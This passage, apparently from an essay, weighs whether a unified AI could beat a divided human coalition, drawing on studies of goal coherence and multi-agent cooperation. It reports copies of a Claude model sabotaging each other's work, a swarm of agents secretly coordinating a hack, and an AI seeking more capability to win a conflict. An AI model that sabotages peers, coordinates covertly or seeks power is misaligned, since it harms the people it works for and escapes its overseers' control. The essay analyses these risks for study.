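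Flexible aims also help a side by letting it abandon a failing campaign. Truman gave up on unifying Korea by force, and South Korea survived. But an AI with a fixed goal could do the same if its goal gave weight to what it was losing. It would have to keep fighting only if its goal gave no value to partial success, as with the AI whose goal was to keep everything.

### Are AI systems' goals stable?

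The physicist and AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) doubts that more intelligent systems will have more stable goals. He points out that people are the cleverest animals but "a hot mess" of inconsistent behaviour. In his survey, one group ranked animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and another ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent were generally ranked as less coherent. The survey measured opinions about coherence, and respondents may simply know more about the contradictions of clever people than about those of ants.

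Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, who include Sohl-Dickstein, tested models directly. They usually gave a model the same task at least 30 times, then split its errors into a consistent part and a part that varied between attempts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Hägele and colleagues define an AI's incoherence as the share of its error that comes from variance rather than bias. An AI that reliably pursued the wrong goal would show mostly bias, so its incoherence would be low. In Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, incoherence rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. The same pattern appeared between longer and shorter attempts at the same question, so question difficulty alone does not explain it. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions but no more coherent, and perhaps less, on the hardest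 ones. Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

Critics think this goes too far. RobertM, in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that the paper's measure of incoherence is only variance's share of total error. If a model's squared bias falls from 0.30 to 0.01 and its variance from 0.10 to 0.03, its incoherence rises from 25% to 75%, even though both kinds of error have fallen. A broken model that gives the same answer to everything would count as perfectly coherent. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments don't settle the conclusion either way. The critics are right that inconsistent answers to science questions are weak evidence about goals, since an AI could vary its tactics from day to day while always pursuing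 the same goal.

Other researchers have measured preferences, with conflicting results. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), Wang, Lobanova and colleagues had 20 models choose between tasks and then start the one they chose. The researchers counted cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. More capable models had fewer cycles when choosing between questions to answer (correlation −0.67). This trend was somewhat weaker when the analysis excluded models that strongly favoured an option because it came first or second. The trend largely disappeared for work tasks.

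Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used a stricter test. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements, from least to most attractive, and asked models to choose between each version and 30 unrelated statements. A coherent model should never choose a statement less often as it becomes more attractive. Models recognised the better version in about 97% of direct comparisons, but on average only 60% of their seven-version sequences passed this test. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80% with reasoning switched on, and GPT-5.4 59%. A single small dip fails a sequence, so the models were less erratic than these figures suggest. Reasoning made the GPT-5.4 models more coherent, but the largest of them was less coherent than the medium-sized one.

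An AI that always chooses the same kind of task may still have no goal that it would defend against a change of instructions. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) reports that models' personas also drift over long sessions, and some models lost track of an assigned goal after inheriting another model's work. It is therefore unproven that the models in these studies have stable goals, but future models may be more likely to have them. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* reports that developers increasingly train for coherence directly, and customers who want an agent to work alone for weeks have good reason to pay for it.

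### Do copies share a goal?

Copies of a model have the same parameters but may have different instructions. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they can use each other as tools, but struggle as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. In one experiment, Anthropic told three copies of the same Claude model to translate the same program into three different languages. None knew about the others at first. With every model tested, the copies soon assumed that the others were deliberately getting in their way, and began to sabotage the others' work while protecting their own.

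The experiment is good evidence that copies of an AI don't automatically cooperate. It also suggests that people could use a wedge strategy against an AI by giving its copies conflicting tasks. But that would work only if the copies still cared about their tasks. If training had given them all the same hidden goal, they might ignore the conflicting instructions. The experiment did not test this possibility.

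Even a shared goal doesn't guarantee coordination. In *CooperBench* (2026), pairs of agents based on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to add two features to the same program. They succeeded 25% of the time, about half as often as one agent that did both jobs. Newer models can do much better with the right organisation. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. One agent led the other 999, and they used a shared database to claim tasks and exchange notes. In earlier attempts, Claude agents had lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The team also had an unusually clear goal, because a program could check every proof.

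Agents sometimes coordinate without being told to. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), a GPT-5.4 model wrote its half of the work to a shared memory in 48 of 50 trials and read another agent's contribution in all 50. Other models, including some from the same company, did this much less often. Such coordination has also happened outside experiments. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* mentions a swarm of OpenAI agents that secretly coordinated to hack another company.

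If people also rely on AI agents, their divisions may carry over to the agents. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai et al., 2026) describes simulations of groups of users who shared things such as a budget or a food order. In all four environments, the groups did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. A designated leader and clearly stated priorities helped when the agents shared a budget. A coalition of governments, each with its own AI adviser, might have similar trouble, while an opponent that used one system for everything would avoid it.

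### How much unity is worth

In *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Sohl-Dickstein suggests a rough way to compare a unified side with a divided one. He treats an entity's effective capability as its total capability multiplied by the share that it applies coherently. Suppose an AI has a capability of 10 and applies 90% of it coherently, while a coalition has 100 and applies 20% coherently. The coalition is still more than twice as effective, by 20 to 9. The AI would overtake it only if the coalition's coherent share fell below 9%.

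Nobody has measured these quantities for a real conflict, and a single number can't account for a lucky provocation or a well-timed offer. Still, the calculation shows why unity alone is unlikely to let a weak AI defeat a strong coalition. If the AI's capability grew to 30, it would lead 27 to 20 with no gain in coherence. Because resources are useful for many aims, an AI with almost any lasting goal might try to increase its capability, and a coalition still arguing about whether to escalate, hold or settle could respond too late.
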